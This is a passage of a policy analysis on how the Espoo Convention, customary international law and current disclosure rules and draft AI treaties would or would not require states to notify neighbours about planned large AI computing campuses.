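A security official might reasonably object that a single list of every large campus is more useful to a saboteur than planning files scattered across dozens of authorities and languages. A major intelligence service can compile such a list itself, but a small armed group may not be able to. The objection is a better argument for restricting who may read the notices than for withholding them altogether.

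Shortening the notice does not help, however, if the exception covers whole projects, because the government then need not send a notice at all. It would therefore be unwise to copy Article 2(8) into a duty for AI campuses and hope that governments read it narrowly, since 28 Parties have already said that it covers border projects. The duty could instead list the details that a state may withhold, such as chip type, network design and customers, and require the state to say when it has withheld them. The notice would always include location and approximate power.

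Governments would probably still demand an exemption for military sites. As a compromise, they could leave out individual military campuses but report their combined power. A state with three such campuses might then declare 2,300 MW without identifying any of them, much as the EU publishes national totals for data centers.

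## Contesting a missing or late notification

A government may learn of a large project across the border from the news because its neighbour sent notice too late or not at all. Under the Espoo Convention, it first asks for information. If the two governments disagree about the likely harm, either can put the question to three experts. A government that thinks its neighbour has broken the Convention can complain to the Implementation Committee. It can negotiate at any stage, and it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if both states have accepted that route.

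| Route | Who can start it | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request under Article 3(7) | A Party that thinks a listed project may affect it | None | Exchange of information and discussions |
| Inquiry commission | Either government, if they disagree about the harm | Two months, extendable by two | Advice |
| Implementation Committee | A Party, or the Committee itself | None | Findings, which go to the Meeting of the Parties |
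| Arbitration | Either state, if both have accepted it | Five months, extendable by five | Binding award |
| ICJ | Either state, if both have accepted it | None | Binding judgment |

The Convention's text does not oblige the Party of origin to stop work while another Party contests a missing or late notification. An arbitral tribunal can recommend interim measures and the ICJ can order them, but few states can bring such a case.

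### Asking for information

Article 3(7) applies when a Party has received no notice of a listed project but thinks the project may cause it significant harm. If that Party asks, the two governments must exchange enough information to discuss whether such harm is likely. If they agree that it is, the rest of the procedure applies as if the Party of origin had sent a notice.

A government can make a request under Article 3(7) by letter, without having to prove anything, but the article sets no deadline for the answer. Italy's letter to France about France's ageing reactors had apparently gone unanswered for two and a half years when the Committee looked into it. Hungary wrote to Ukraine about the Muzhiyevo gold mine on 9 December 2021. The Committee was still urging Ukraine to hand over the documents at its session in August and September 2023, according to UNECE's report, and warned that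 it might open a formal case. Russia's invasion explains some of Ukraine's silence.

A government may also decide not to ask. When the Netherlands extended the life of its Borssele reactor to 2033, it told the neighbouring Flemish region of Belgium but not the national authorities of Belgium or Germany. Germany heard about the proceedings at a bilateral meeting in September 2012, and later told the Committee that it did not consider Article 3(7) applicable. The Committee agreed with Greenpeace Netherlands that the Dutch had extended the reactor's life, but it closed the case in 2023 because, on these facts, it had no strong suspicion that they had breached the duty to notify. A neighbour that knows about a project and does not act probably makes a later complaint harder for everyone.

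Article 3(7) covers only listed projects, so Sweden could invoke it if the one-gigawatt campus on the Finnish bank of the Torne had its own gas-fired power station. If the developer had kept listed projects out of the campus, Sweden could ask only for discussions under Article 2(5), which do not lead to an inquiry.

### The inquiry commission

UNECE's public brochure presents the inquiry as a way to prevent disputes about the Convention. The commission advises only on the scientific question of whether a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across the border. It cannot rule that a government has broken the Convention or order anyone to stop building.

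Appendix IV sets out the procedure. Each government appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president who is not a national or resident of either country and has not been involved in the case before. Both governments must give the commission the documents it needs, and they normally share the costs equally. The commission decides by majority, and any member can add a dissenting view.

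A government that refuses to take part in an inquiry can delay it but not prevent it. If the government has not appointed an expert within a month, UNECE's executive secretary has two months to choose the commission's president. The president then gives the government another month, after which the executive secretary has two more months to appoint the missing expert. Setting up the commission can therefore take up to six months, and its opinion can take another four. If both governments cooperate, the whole process should take no more than seven months.

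Even ten months would be quick for an international dispute. But governments appear to have used the inquiry procedure only once, for the Bystroe Canal. One likely reason is that an inquiry settles only the scientific question, so a government that wins may still have to bring a new complaint to the Implementation Committee to establish a breach. The Committee's rules bar it from considering a complaint while an inquiry into the same matter is under way.

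### The Implementation Committee

The Parties nominate the Committee's eight members. A member stays out of cases involving their own country, as the Hungarian member did when the Committee discussed Muzhiyevo.

A Party can complain about another Party or report its own difficulties. The Committee can also act on its own initiative after hearing from someone else, so in practice private groups can bring it cases. This is useful when the neighbouring government would rather not start a dispute. At the 2023 session, the Committee began work on three new matters, all from environmental groups: a German liquefied natural gas terminal in the Baltic, a gold and copper mine in North Macedonia near Bulgaria, and several Bulgarian mining projects near Greece.

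The Committee writes to the government concerned and considers its answers. If it reaches a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", it opens a formal case and invites the government to a hearing. It then sends draft findings to the government for comment and passes the final version to the next Meeting of the Parties, which decides whether to endorse it. The Committee planned three sessions for 2024. The Parties usually meet once every three years, so a finding made a month after a Meeting can wait almost three years for endorsement.

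The Parties can declare that a state is in breach, recommend what it should do, require it to report on progress and issue a formal caution, but they cannot fine it. Harsher measures can lead a state to withdraw. In 2021 the Parties to the Aarhus Convention suspended Belarus's special rights under that treaty because of its treatment of environmental activists, and Belarus left the following year.

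### Negotiation and the courts

Under Article 15, Parties that disagree about what the Convention means or how it applies must first negotiate or use another method they both accept. If that fails, either can go to arbitration or the ICJ only if both have accepted the same route, for that dispute or by a general declaration. Few Parties have made such a declaration. An arbitral tribunal under Appendix VII has three members, much like an inquiry commission, but its award is final and binding. None of the disputes over Bystroe, Ostrovets and Tricastin has gone to arbitration or the ICJ.

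EU members can sue one another in a stronger court, the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland there over Turów, an open-cast lignite mine near their border that Czech residents blamed for draining their wells. Poland had extended the mining permit without a new environmental assessment. In May the Court ordered Poland to stop mining while the case continued. Poland refused, and in September the Court fined it €500,000 a day. The two governments settled in February 2022, agreeing on €45 million in compensation for the Czech side and measures to protect the groundwater.

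The mine stayed open, but the Czech government reached a settlement within a year of suing. Its claim relied on EU law, and the Espoo Convention provides nothing comparable for a country whose neighbour is outside the EU.

### The Bystroe Canal

In May 2004 Ukraine began dredging a shipping channel through the Bystroe arm of the Danube delta, so ships could reach the Black Sea without using Romania's Sulina canal. The two countries share the delta, one of Europe's most important wetlands. Ukraine had not notified Romania under the Convention.

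Romania complained to the Implementation Committee that same month, then asked for an inquiry in August. Ukraine had opened the first phase of the channel by the end of August. The inquiry commission published its opinion in July 2006, almost two years after Romania's request. Its experts unanimously concluded that the channel was likely to cause significant harm across the border, partly by altering the flow of water and damaging the habitats of fish and birds.

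The opinion could not stop the project. Romania complained to the Committee again in January 2007, and that December Ukraine made its final decision to go ahead with the second phase. In May 2008 the Meeting of the Parties found Ukraine in breach, in a decision published with UNECE's report of the meeting. The Parties also issued a caution, to take effect at the end of October unless Ukraine stopped the works and withdrew the December decision.

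The case was still open at the Parties' meeting in December 2020. By then the channel had been in use, with interruptions, for sixteen years. It became far more valuable in 2022, when Russia's invasion closed most of Ukraine's sea ports and grain exporters turned to the Danube. In February 2023 Ukraine announced that ships drawing 6.5 metres could use the channel, up from 3.9 metres. Romania suspected that Ukraine had deepened it again, while Ukraine described the work as maintenance.

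The two governments also made some progress, signing a bilateral agreement in November 2022. On 3 May 2023 Ukraine sent Romania the assessment documents for a new project to reconstruct the channel, and Romania consulted its public on them. The Committee acknowledged these steps and the difficulty of carrying out the Convention during a war, but still considered Ukraine in breach, nineteen years after the dredging began. Romania got a poor result even though it used the Convention's procedures more or less as the drafters intended and won at every stage.

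### The Ostrovets nuclear power station

In 2008, Belarus notified Lithuania of its first nuclear power station, so this dispute was about what happened after the notice. Belarus had chosen a site at Ostrovets, about 20 kilometres from the border and 50 from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Lithuania wanted to know why Belarus had preferred it to sites further away.

Lithuania complained to the Committee in June 2011. In March 2013 the Committee found faults in Belarus's procedure, including how it had consulted Lithuania and considered other sites. Belarus had prepared the site by then, but it did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until that November. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the Committee's findings in June 2014, by which time both reactors were under construction.

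After the Parties deadlocked at their 2017 meeting in Minsk, Lithuania waited almost two more years for a decision. In February 2019 the Parties found that Belarus had still not properly justified its choice of site. The first reactor began supplying electricity on 3 November 2020 and the second in May 2023. A few months later the Committee was still reviewing annual reports from the two governments and their comments on each other's reports.

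A government can correct some procedural faults late, for example by translating a document or holding another hearing, but it cannot move a reactor. Once the buildings were up, an explanation of why Belarus had rejected the other sites would have been of little use to the people of Vilnius. Lithuania responded most effectively outside the Convention, by stopping its electricity trade with Belarus on the day the plant started.

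Belarus still uses the Espoo procedure. According to ELTA's *Visuomenė kviečiama teikti pastabas dėl Baltarusijoje planuojamos radioaktyviųjų atliekų aikštelės*, a Lithuanian press release from July 2026, Belarus sent Lithuania an assessment report on a planned site for storing and disposing of radioactive waste, and Lithuania invited its public to comment. But Belarus also wants to expand the Ostrovets plant. In Kauno diena's *Su TATENA vadovu susitikęs Kęstutis Budrys*, a newspaper report from October 2026, Lithuania's foreign minister warns that the expansion would increase the threat.

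### Tricastin-1

France had more warning than Ukraine. In February 2022 the Committee reminded France by letter that extending a reactor's life could have cross-border effects. On 29 June 2023 the French nuclear regulator set the conditions for running the first reactor at Tricastin beyond 40 years, and on 7 July it authorised the modifications. The regulator announced the June decision only on 10 August, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025).

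French law has no concept of a reactor's design life. The regulator reviews each reactor every ten years and may allow it to continue operating, so France could argue that it had not extended any reactor's lifetime. The Committee thought this irrelevant. The regulator had written that the designers assumed 40 years of service, and that running the reactors for longer required new studies or replacement equipment.

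The Committee also saw signs of a "major change" to the plant. The regulator had expressly authorised the operator to modify it "in a noticeable way". The work was costing an average of €235 million per reactor, which would come to about €7.5 billion across the 32 reactors the Committee was examining.

Most of that money was for safety. The modifications would make a core meltdown less likely and reduce the release of radioactive material if one happened, so France could reasonably say that the modified reactor would pose less danger to Italy than before. But the reactor could not have kept running without the review and the modifications, so compared with closure, the decision gave Italy additional years of risk. I think closure is the better comparison, since an assessment must consider not going ahead at all. Using it is awkward, though, because an operator's safety work then becomes evidence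 that it should have consulted neighbouring countries.

The Committee opened a formal case in September 2023 and invited France to a hearing in June 2024. It found France in breach in November 2025, more than two years after the regulator's decision. The finding then had to wait for the Meeting of the Parties on 1–4 December 2026.

Before that meeting, campaign groups from Germany, Switzerland and Luxembourg accused France of planning to block the finding. In their press release, reprinted in English in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026), they also claimed that the Committee had identified 13 other French extensions that break the rules. Janzing's *Französisches AKW Tricastin-1* (2026), in the German newspaper taz, reported the groups' warning that the case would set a precedent. As of 5 December, the day after the meeting was due to end under the United Nations timetable,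 there appeared to be no public report of what the Parties had decided.

France had already changed its practice for some other reactors. It notified other countries of the safety review of the first reactor at Chinon, which Umweltbundesamt's *NPP Chinon LTO* (2025) treats as a lifetime extension under the Convention. It did the same for the third and fourth reactors at Tricastin, according to Environment Agency Austria's *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026). By June 2026 France had put six old reactors through an environmental assessment, according to Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026), though Joint Project complains that these assessments do not consider alternatives, such as other sources of electricity. France began notifying its neighbours before any vote by the Parties, which suggests that pressure from the Committee can work without a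 formal decision.

### Why the 2023 meeting ended in December 2024

The Parties met in Geneva in December 2023 to consider the Committee's latest cases. The Committee had prepared draft decisions on Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Ukraine, among others. The Parties could not close the meeting and had to resume it on 10 December 2024.

In statements at the resumed meeting, which the Council of the European Union published, the EU expressed regret about this without explaining it. Judging by the agenda, the Parties appear to have been unable to finish adopting the decisions and a political declaration. The EU said there was "no consensus between the Parties" on the decisions and that it could not present a unified position, so its members would vote individually. The statements do not record the results. Disagreement inside the EU is a likely but unproven reason for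 the delay, because the EU's 27 members have most of the votes.

The EU normally votes as a bloc, so its members must first agree on a position. A member state facing an adverse finding can use those talks to seek softer wording or a postponement, and other members may accept this to keep the bloc together. When members vote individually, that state has one vote out of 44. This makes it harder for a government like France's to protect itself, but nobody can then count on 27 votes to pass a decision against Belarus or Ukraine.

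Because of the delay, the states concerned spent another year without a new decision on what they should do, and governments that had followed the procedure had to attend a second meeting to hear the result.

### What binds states outside the Convention

States outside the Espoo Convention, such as the United States, Russia and China, still have duties under customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Court of Justice has explained what customary law requires of a state planning a potentially harmful project, mainly in disputes between Latin American countries that had not joined Espoo.

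#### Pulp Mills (2010)

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the River Uruguay, its border with Argentina, but only one was built there. A 1975 treaty between the two countries required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before authorising the mills. Argentina sued at the International Court of Justice in May 2006, and the mill opened in November 2007. On 20 April 2010, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill was causing unlawful pollution. The Court considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy, so the mill stayed open.

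The case is best known for the Court's more general statement that international law may now require an EIA wherever a planned industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. This applies even to states that have never signed an EIA treaty. However, the Court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law, and found that none of the texts Argentina cited required Uruguay to consult people living across the river.

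#### Costa Rica and Nicaragua (2015)

The Court's judgment of 16 December 2015 set out the duties in sequence. A state must first check whether its project risks significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out an EIA before starting. If the EIA confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

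Costa Rica had started building a road of about 160 kilometres in December 2010, much of it beside Nicaragua's San Juan River, without an EIA. It argued that a border crisis with Nicaragua had created an emergency. The Court was not persuaded that there was an emergency, which should worry governments that hope to excuse a missing notice merely by citing security, as Poland did over the Białowieża barrier. The Court ruled that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out an EIA, so it did not consider whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua.

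Under customary law, a neighbouring state hears about a project much later than it would under Espoo. An Espoo notice goes out before the assessment is complete, so the neighbour can influence what the assessment covers. Under customary law, the state planning the project does its own assessment first and must notify the neighbour only if that assessment confirms a risk. If a careless assessment finds no risk, the state may never notify anyone, and the neighbour has no inquiry commission to turn to. Customary law also lacks a list of projects like Espoo's.

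#### The climate advisory opinion (2025)

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ advised that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the climate, and that the duty binds states whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. The court said the care required of states includes assessing risky activities and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts tend to treat them as authoritative.

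The customary duty therefore covers some of the purely global effects that Espoo excludes, so other states can argue that it applies to the emissions of a gas-fired campus in Kansas. The argument is fairly weak for a single site. The 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the one-gigawatt campus would be about 0.01% of the world's annual fossil fuel emissions, which a government could easily call insignificant.

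None of these cases requires a state to announce that it is building computing capacity. The nearest thing to a duty to warn about a non-environmental danger comes from *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the ICJ held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors because it had failed to warn ships of a minefield in its waters. The case is a weak precedent for a campus that has not trained anything yet, because Albania must have known about the mines and they were an immediate danger to any passing ship.

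A state may also struggle to get its complaint to court, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China and Russia have given none. A neighbour that accused any of them of failing to notify could probably do no more than make the accusation publicly.

### How well the remedies work

A remedy for a missing notice should ideally come before construction, when the neighbour can still influence the project, and it should lead the state to change course. The record on both is poor:

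| Case | Work or authorisation | First adverse finding | Did the state change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystroe | Dredging from May 2004 | July 2006 | Partly, with documents for a new project in 2023 |
| Ostrovets | First concrete in November 2013 | March 2013 | Not on the site |
| Tricastin-1 | Authorised June–July 2023 | November 2025 | Not for this reactor, but for several others |
| Uruguay's pulp mill | Opened November 2007 | April 2010 | The mill stayed, with joint monitoring of the river |
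| Costa Rica's road | Work from December 2010 | December 2015 | It accepted a duty to assess further risky work |

Only the finding on Ostrovets came before the main construction work, and Belarus built the plant anyway, so an early finding was not enough by itself to stop the project. Belarus had a strong political commitment to the plant and a Russian loan to pay for it, and the Committee could only make recommendations.

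Governments were more willing to change their practice on later projects. France notified its neighbours about later reactors, and Britain notified other states about Sizewell C after the dispute over Hinkley Point C. Five cases are too few to be sure of a pattern, and all five are disputes that went badly enough to become public. They would not include a government that quietly sent a notice after receiving an Article 3(7) request, so the table probably understates how well the Convention works.

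Repeated dealings help to explain the improvement. France will need decisions on dozens of reactors and has to work with Italy and Germany on other matters, so it has more reason to care about its record than a government that intends to build only one canal.

Some other treaties can pause a project while states talk. Under the UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers, a neighbour that was not notified of a planned project can ask for a pause when it requests consultations. The planning state must then hold off for six months unless the two agree otherwise. Such a pause would have helped Romania more than the caution it obtained in 2008. It would also give a builder a reason to notify early, since a notice would be less of a burden than the delay. But an unfriendly neighbour could request a pause simply to obstruct the project.

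The case for a pause is stronger for AI campuses because companies can build them quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it took 122 days in 2024 to bring the first 100,000 chips into operation at its Memphis site, a disused factory. An Espoo inquiry could take seven months, even with two cooperative governments. By the time the experts gave their opinion, such a campus could have been running for three months and might already have trained a model.

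## What AI campuses must disclose now and what treaty proposals would add

As of late 2026, a company that builds or runs an AI campus must give information about it to bodies such as permitting authorities, the European Commission and sometimes its banks. Hardly any of this information reaches another government before construction. Researchers have drafted international agreements under which states would declare far more, but those declarations would mostly cover chips already in place.

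### Annual reporting in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. The one-gigawatt campus is 2,000 times that threshold.

The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so an operator that opened a campus on 1 January 2027 would not have to report on it until 15 May 2028, more than sixteen months later.

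While the campus is under construction, the operator has nothing to report, because even a finished hall has no installed IT power until it contains equipment. Installed IT power is the combined nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. Once the campus is running, the operator must give its name and contact details, the owner, the municipality, the month of opening, and figures such as energy use and floor area. It must also state whether customers bring their own servers or use the operator's, but the descriptive part of the form has no entry for AI. If a campus houses several data centers, each needs a separate report, so a reader would have to add up the reports to find the size of the whole site.

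Other states see only national totals, because the figures for individual sites are confidential. The directive behind the regulation also requires operators to publish some information themselves, but lets them leave out trade secrets.

The EU is adding a public label for data centers, similar to the energy labels on refrigerators. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, explains that each site would receive A to G grades for energy and water use, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. A Swedish official could then look up a Finnish campus. But both grades are based on ratios, such as litres of water per kWh of computing, so they don't show how large the campus is.

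The July draft would also let operators report voluntarily while a site is still being designed or built. That could bring planned campuses into the European database for the first time, although an operator that preferred secrecy could decline. Sites for defence and civil protection would be exempt. The Commission approved the scheme in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to respond. The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards, on which the public can comment until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

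### Environmental assessment in the EU

Before construction, European authorities learn most about a campus from its environmental assessment. Because the EIA Directive does not list data centers, whether a campus needs an assessment usually depends on its power supply or on how the authorities classify the site. Annex I of the Directive covers large projects, while Annex II includes smaller power plants, industrial estates and urban development. Each government decides which Annex II projects to assess, case by case or by setting its own thresholds, so the same campus could need a full assessment in one member state and none in another.

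The Directive has its own cross-border duty for projects in both annexes. A Finnish campus whose generators had a combined fuel power of 200 MW would fall below the Espoo threshold, but Finland would still have to send Sweden a description if it knew that the campus was likely to have significant environmental effects there. Sweden could also ask for one if it was likely to suffer such effects. As under Espoo, however, the duty depends on environmental harm.

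No public record appears to exist of a data center going through cross-border notification. One may exist but be hard to find, because governments publish their notices separately and may list a data center under its power station. The data center planned at Forssa has enough backup generators to be on the Espoo list, but the town is in the interior of southern Finland. The first case is more likely to be a campus near a border with its own gas-fired power station.

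#### Proposals to speed up approval

European governments want more data centers and faster approvals. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying and harmonising the rules for building data centers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. According to Digitalisation World's *EUDCA backs new cloud and AI development act*, an industry association supports the proposal and welcomes acceleration zones, fixed permit timelines, and "strategic project" status for some data centers. That status could make it easier for a government to claim a security exception. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments more generally.

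Faster approval leaves neighbouring countries less time to use the information they receive, even if they receive just as much. The countries that Poland consulted about Baltica-1 needed months to reply and comment. Assessing a whole zone in advance raises another problem, because a neighbour may hear about the zone years before anyone proposes a particular campus there. By the time a company applies, the authorities may think they have already consulted the neighbour.

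### Federal permitting in the United States

Under an American executive order of 23 July 2025, a data center project can qualify for federal support and faster permits if it needs more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI, if its developer commits at least $500 million, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The support includes loans, grants and tax incentives, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*. Meeting the 100 MW threshold does not oblige a developer to announce the project.

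Qualifying projects may also avoid a full review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess projects they approve or fund. The order tells agencies to identify "categorical exclusions", types of action that normally need no detailed assessment. Many campuses would not need a federal assessment anyway, because they are on private land and need no federal permit or money. These campuses still need state and local permits for their buildings and generators.

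The order also reduces the number of single-site reviews. It requires consultation on endangered species to cover construction over the next ten years (DLA Piper, 2025). This saves time if many projects raise the same issues, but it probably produces less information about each campus.

The administration's AI Action Plan went further. FedScoop reported that it sought a nationwide water permit for sites as large as a modern AI data center, without a "Pre-Construction Notification". These notifications go to the Army Corps of Engineers, not to foreign governments, but the plan would still have removed one way the Corps learns of planned sites.

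A foreign official may learn about some American campuses from public records. Federal officials can put a qualifying project on a public website that tracks permits, and local planning files are often open to the public. But the order does not require anyone to tell another government.

#### The reporting duty that President Trump revoked

An earlier American order, issued by President Biden in October 2023, came closer to early notice. It required companies to report the location and computing power of any very large cluster that they acquired, developed or possessed. A cluster is a group of connected chips that can work together. The initial threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

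In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, including plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The reports would have gone only to the American government, but companies would have had to disclose planned clusters because of their size, without anyone having to predict the harm they might cause.

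### What developers tell their banks

Banks may learn about a campus before any government does. The Equator Principles are voluntary standards that banks use to manage the environmental and social risks of large projects. Their May 2026 guidance encourages banks to get involved while a data center is still a concept, because the developer may not yet have settled the site, the cooling system or the electricity supply. It recommends a project description that includes layout plans, the cooling technology, the backup power and the carbon intensity of the local grid.

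The guidance tells banks to decide how closely to examine a project by whether its potential harm is significant (category A), limited (B) or minimal (C), rather than by its size in megawatts. A campus on undeveloped land with its own fossil-fuel power station would probably be in category A, while new equipment in an existing building might be in category C. The guidance advises banks to be cautious until the developer provides enough information to justify a lower category. An independent consultant must review the documents for all category A projects and some in category B.

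One recommendation does depend on size. If a data center's operational emissions exceed 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the guidance recommends assessing how the move away from fossil fuels could affect the data center. On the assumptions used for the one-gigawatt campus, a site with only about 23 MW of IT power would emit that much in a year if it generated all its own electricity from gas.

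The guidance also lets each bank consider a data center's intended purpose, in line with the bank's own list of sensitive industries. A bank could therefore ask whether a campus will train AI models or serve a foreign military, which a government doesn't need to know to assess diesel exhaust.

However, most of this information stays with the bank and its consultants. Borrowers must put at least a summary of the environmental assessment online for category A projects, but they need not send it to a neighbouring government. The Principles also apply only to certain kinds of finance, such as loans for a specific project, so a large technology company can avoid them by paying for a campus out of its own profits.

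### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

Early proposals for AI treaties focused on limiting training and catching violations. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an international cap on the computing used to train a model. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues surveyed ways to check compliance, including satellite images, energy monitoring and inspections. Later proposals describe in more detail what a state would have to declare about its facilities.

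The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until the world can develop it safely. The researchers accept that this does not yet have enough political support.

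Article V would require each state to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover some university laboratories as well as AI campuses. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast enough connections or worked on a common task, so a company could not avoid the rule just by dividing its chips between two rooms.

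The threshold comes from the draft's limits on training. A run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval, and one of more than 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal unless the coalition made an exception. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years for the higher one. On the same assumptions, a one-gigawatt campus with a million H100-equivalents would reach the higher limit in about 17 minutes. A real training run would probably be less efficient, but inspectors who first heard of the campus a week after it opened could still be far too late.

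#### When a state would have to declare a campus

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to submit a register of its clusters, listing their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged alternative, in which states would declare and centralise sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those of more than 10,000 within the following thirty.

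Article V has no separate deadline for announcing a planned campus. A state would, however, have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own territory, and wait for approval. It could therefore lawfully leave the coalition unaware of a new campus until two weeks before the first chips arrive. The coalition could then refuse to let the chips in, which is a much stronger power than Espoo gives a neighbour, but the campus would be nearly finished by that point.

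The register and the notices would go to a new Coalition Technical Body, overseen by an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Article V does not require states to send the register directly to all the other Parties, so a smaller country might have to rely mainly on the coalition's inspectors.

The draft takes these rules from arms control. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, governments declared their largest warships and told one another when they replaced a ship. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of sites with strategic weapons. Scher and colleagues also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared 97 production facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These precedents support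 declaring sensitive places to other states, but most concern weapons or facilities that already existed.

#### Smaller steps before a full agreement

An appendix describes one way to build up to the full treaty. At an early stage, the United States and China would confidentially share information with each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. They would also announce major training runs in advance. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large data centers they have.

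These disclosures would resemble an Espoo notice more than Article V does, because they would go directly from one government to another. A country could also make them without first agreeing to stop AI development. But an annual list of systems and the hardware that runs them would probably miss a campus still under construction. Advance notice of a training run also comes too late to affect where a company builds or how much power it orders.

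### Two reports on checking what states declare

A declaration has limited value if other states cannot check it. Two reports on verification describe what governments might declare and how others could verify the declarations. Neither contains a full draft treaty.

#### Declaring large clusters and how companies use them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A large cluster is one with thousands of high-end chips under one organisation's control, even if the chips are in different places. The report leaves the exact number to policymakers but suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical.

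A government or an independent organisation could check the declarations in six largely separate ways: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images could help but would not be enough by themselves.

A company's declaration of ownership is less sensitive than its declaration of use, which could include its models and training data. An enemy might use a list of sites to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that a similar danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. That exchange supports including a campus's location in a notice, but it was made on equal terms, and a country with many campuses may not want to inform one that has none.

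The proposal appears to concern clusters that already exist. A company could hardly declare the use of chips it has not installed, and the report's definition of ownership does not clearly cover chips ordered for future delivery.

#### Tracking chips or data centers

A government could instead ask other states to declare their data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a rule for sites above 5 MW and find several problems with it. The rule would cover computers that run classified government networks, and it would require inspections of hundreds or thousands of sites, although AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-center power use at the time.

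A determined state could also spread its chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so it would be easy to hide. They think a government that wanted to cheat might accept a 30% increase in cost to do this.

They therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. States would report which data centers contain AI chips and keep a register of where the chips are and who owns them. Inspectors would check a random sample and could install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips. This follows nuclear treaties that allow similar monitoring. They expect it to take at least two more years to develop chips that can securely report their own location.

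Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction as well as tracking chips, so their proposal covers sites that are not yet running. But they do not say how far in advance a state should announce a new data center, or to whom. Their objection to relying on data centers matters more for catching cheats than for giving early warning, because a government can learn a lot about the largest commercial campuses from a list of sites, even if the list misses a secret network of small ones.

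### The missing notice

None of these rules and proposals requires one state to tell another about a planned AI campus simply because of its size.

| Rule or proposal | Size trigger | When it applies | Planned sites? | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU annual reports | 500 kW of IT power | By 15 May, for the previous year | No | The Commission and the host state; other states see totals |
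| EU label, July 2026 draft | 500 kW of IT power | First labels by 15 August 2027 | Voluntary | Everyone, but mainly efficiency ratings |
| EIA Directive | 300 MW for combustion plants; varies for smaller ones | Before approval | Yes | The host state's authorities and public; another state if significant harm there is likely |
| US order of July 2025 | More than 100 MW of new load for AI | When a developer seeks support or permits | Yes | Federal agencies, and sometimes the public |
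| Equator Principles | None in MW | Before the loan, ideally at the concept stage | Yes | Banks and consultants; a public summary for category A |
| Draft superintelligence agreement, Article V | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Within 120 days, then every 90; 14 days before chips move | Only when chips are about to arrive | The Coalition Technical Body |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips | At intervals that the verifier chooses | Apparently not | A government or independent verifier |
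| Scher and Thiergart | Not fixed | Continuous tracking of chips | Construction monitoring, without a notice period | Inspectors and the keeper of the register |

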